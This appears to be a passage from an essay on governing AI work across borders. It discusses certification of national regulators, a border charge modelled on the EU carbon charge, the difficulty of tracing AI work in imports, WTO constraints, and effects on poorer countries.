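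Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a way to reach such work in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify countries whose regulators enforce agreed standards on AI, and those regulators would license the firms. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The pump could enter Germany if Turkey were certified, without anyone having to inspect the factory's software.

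Aviation is a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments on how well they supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country with a poor rating can't add flights to the United States. It downgraded India in January 2014. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015. The airlines that lost business had a strong reason to press their government, which is the effect Trager and colleagues want.

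They designed the system for safety standards. Countries that agree on how to test dangerous models may still disagree about severance pay or a tax on agents, so adding labor rules to the certificate would probably leave fewer countries in the club. *AI regulation* predicts that governments will form clubs of this sort to limit arbitrage while avoiding a different rulebook in every country.

A border charge would be milder than a ban. The EU has one for carbon, which since January 2026 has applied to imports such as steel, cement and aluminum. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at a price linked to what European producers pay, and can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad. A steel mill therefore gains less by moving to a country without a carbon price. An AI version would charge the importer of the pump the levy that a German manufacturer pays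 on its agents. If Turkey had a similar levy, the importer would owe only the difference.

A border charge on the AI work in a physical product is likely to be a much smaller share of the price than a carbon charge on steel. A ton of ordinary steel causes roughly two tons of emissions, so at 75 euros per ton of emissions the full carbon charge would be 150 euros on a product worth perhaps 650. If a pump costs 1,000 euros and contains 20 euros of AI work, a 20 percent levy on that work would be 4 euros. Few manufacturers would move to save 0.4 percent, and collecting the charge could cost more than it raised. An AI border charge would make more sense for products that are almost entirely AI work, such as software or engineering drawings, but these do not pass through customs.

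### Can anyone trace it?

A customs officer can't tell whether a person or an AI agent drew the pump. An auditor can estimate a steel mill's emissions from the fuel it bought, but AI work leaves no comparable trace in the finished product. The factory's records might show what it spent on tokens, unless it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The work might also have happened in a third country, for instance if a Turkish company with a certificate bought its drawings from a design office without one.

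Governments can act without such evidence. When importers can't document emissions, the EU's carbon charge uses default values, and an AI charge could assume a typical share of AI work for each industry. Such defaults would treat a factory that employs people in its offices like one that has replaced them with AI, which removes any reward for keeping them. American law on forced labor goes further than default values. Since 2022 customs officers have presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise. Certification deals with purchases from a third country by requiring every member to refuse AI work from nonmembers, but each member then has to find out what its own companies buy.

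### Trade law and poorer countries

WTO rules generally forbid members to treat similar products differently because of their origin. A government could argue that a pump designed by AI isn't similar to one that wasn't, and it can also rely on exceptions, such as the one for protecting human health. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets didn't protect sea turtles, because the United States had insisted on its own methods and had treated some countries better than others. It accepted a more flexible version in 2001. That version effectively certified countries, so a similar system for AI safety could probably survive a challenge if it accepted different rules that worked equally well.

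A measure to protect office jobs would be much harder to defend, since the WTO exceptions cover prison labor but not unemployment. A charge that matches a domestic levy is safer legally than a ban, though Russia has challenged the EU's carbon charge at the WTO. An unfavorable ruling might have little effect for now, because the losing side can block it by appealing to a body that has had no judges since 2020. Countries that feel cheated may prefer to retaliate with tariffs, which would quickly hurt a large exporter such as Germany.

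Poorer countries could lose the most. Kenya, for example, would have to build an AI regulator before its firms could sell to certified countries, and until then even careful companies would be shut out because their government lacked the money. The EU bans most airlines from some countries but admits individual ones that pass its checks, and an AI certification system could likewise admit individual firms. Certification might also save small exporters money. A firm that screens transactions for European clients now has to work out by itself whether the AI Act covers each of its outputs, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* advises such firms to record where every output goes, who can see it and which decisions it influences. Under certification, the firm would deal with one regulator at home.

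Rich countries could also pay for the regulators or return the revenue from a border charge to the countries it came from. Exempting the poorest countries would be simpler, but then the Turkish factory could buy its drawings from an agent hosted in one of them.
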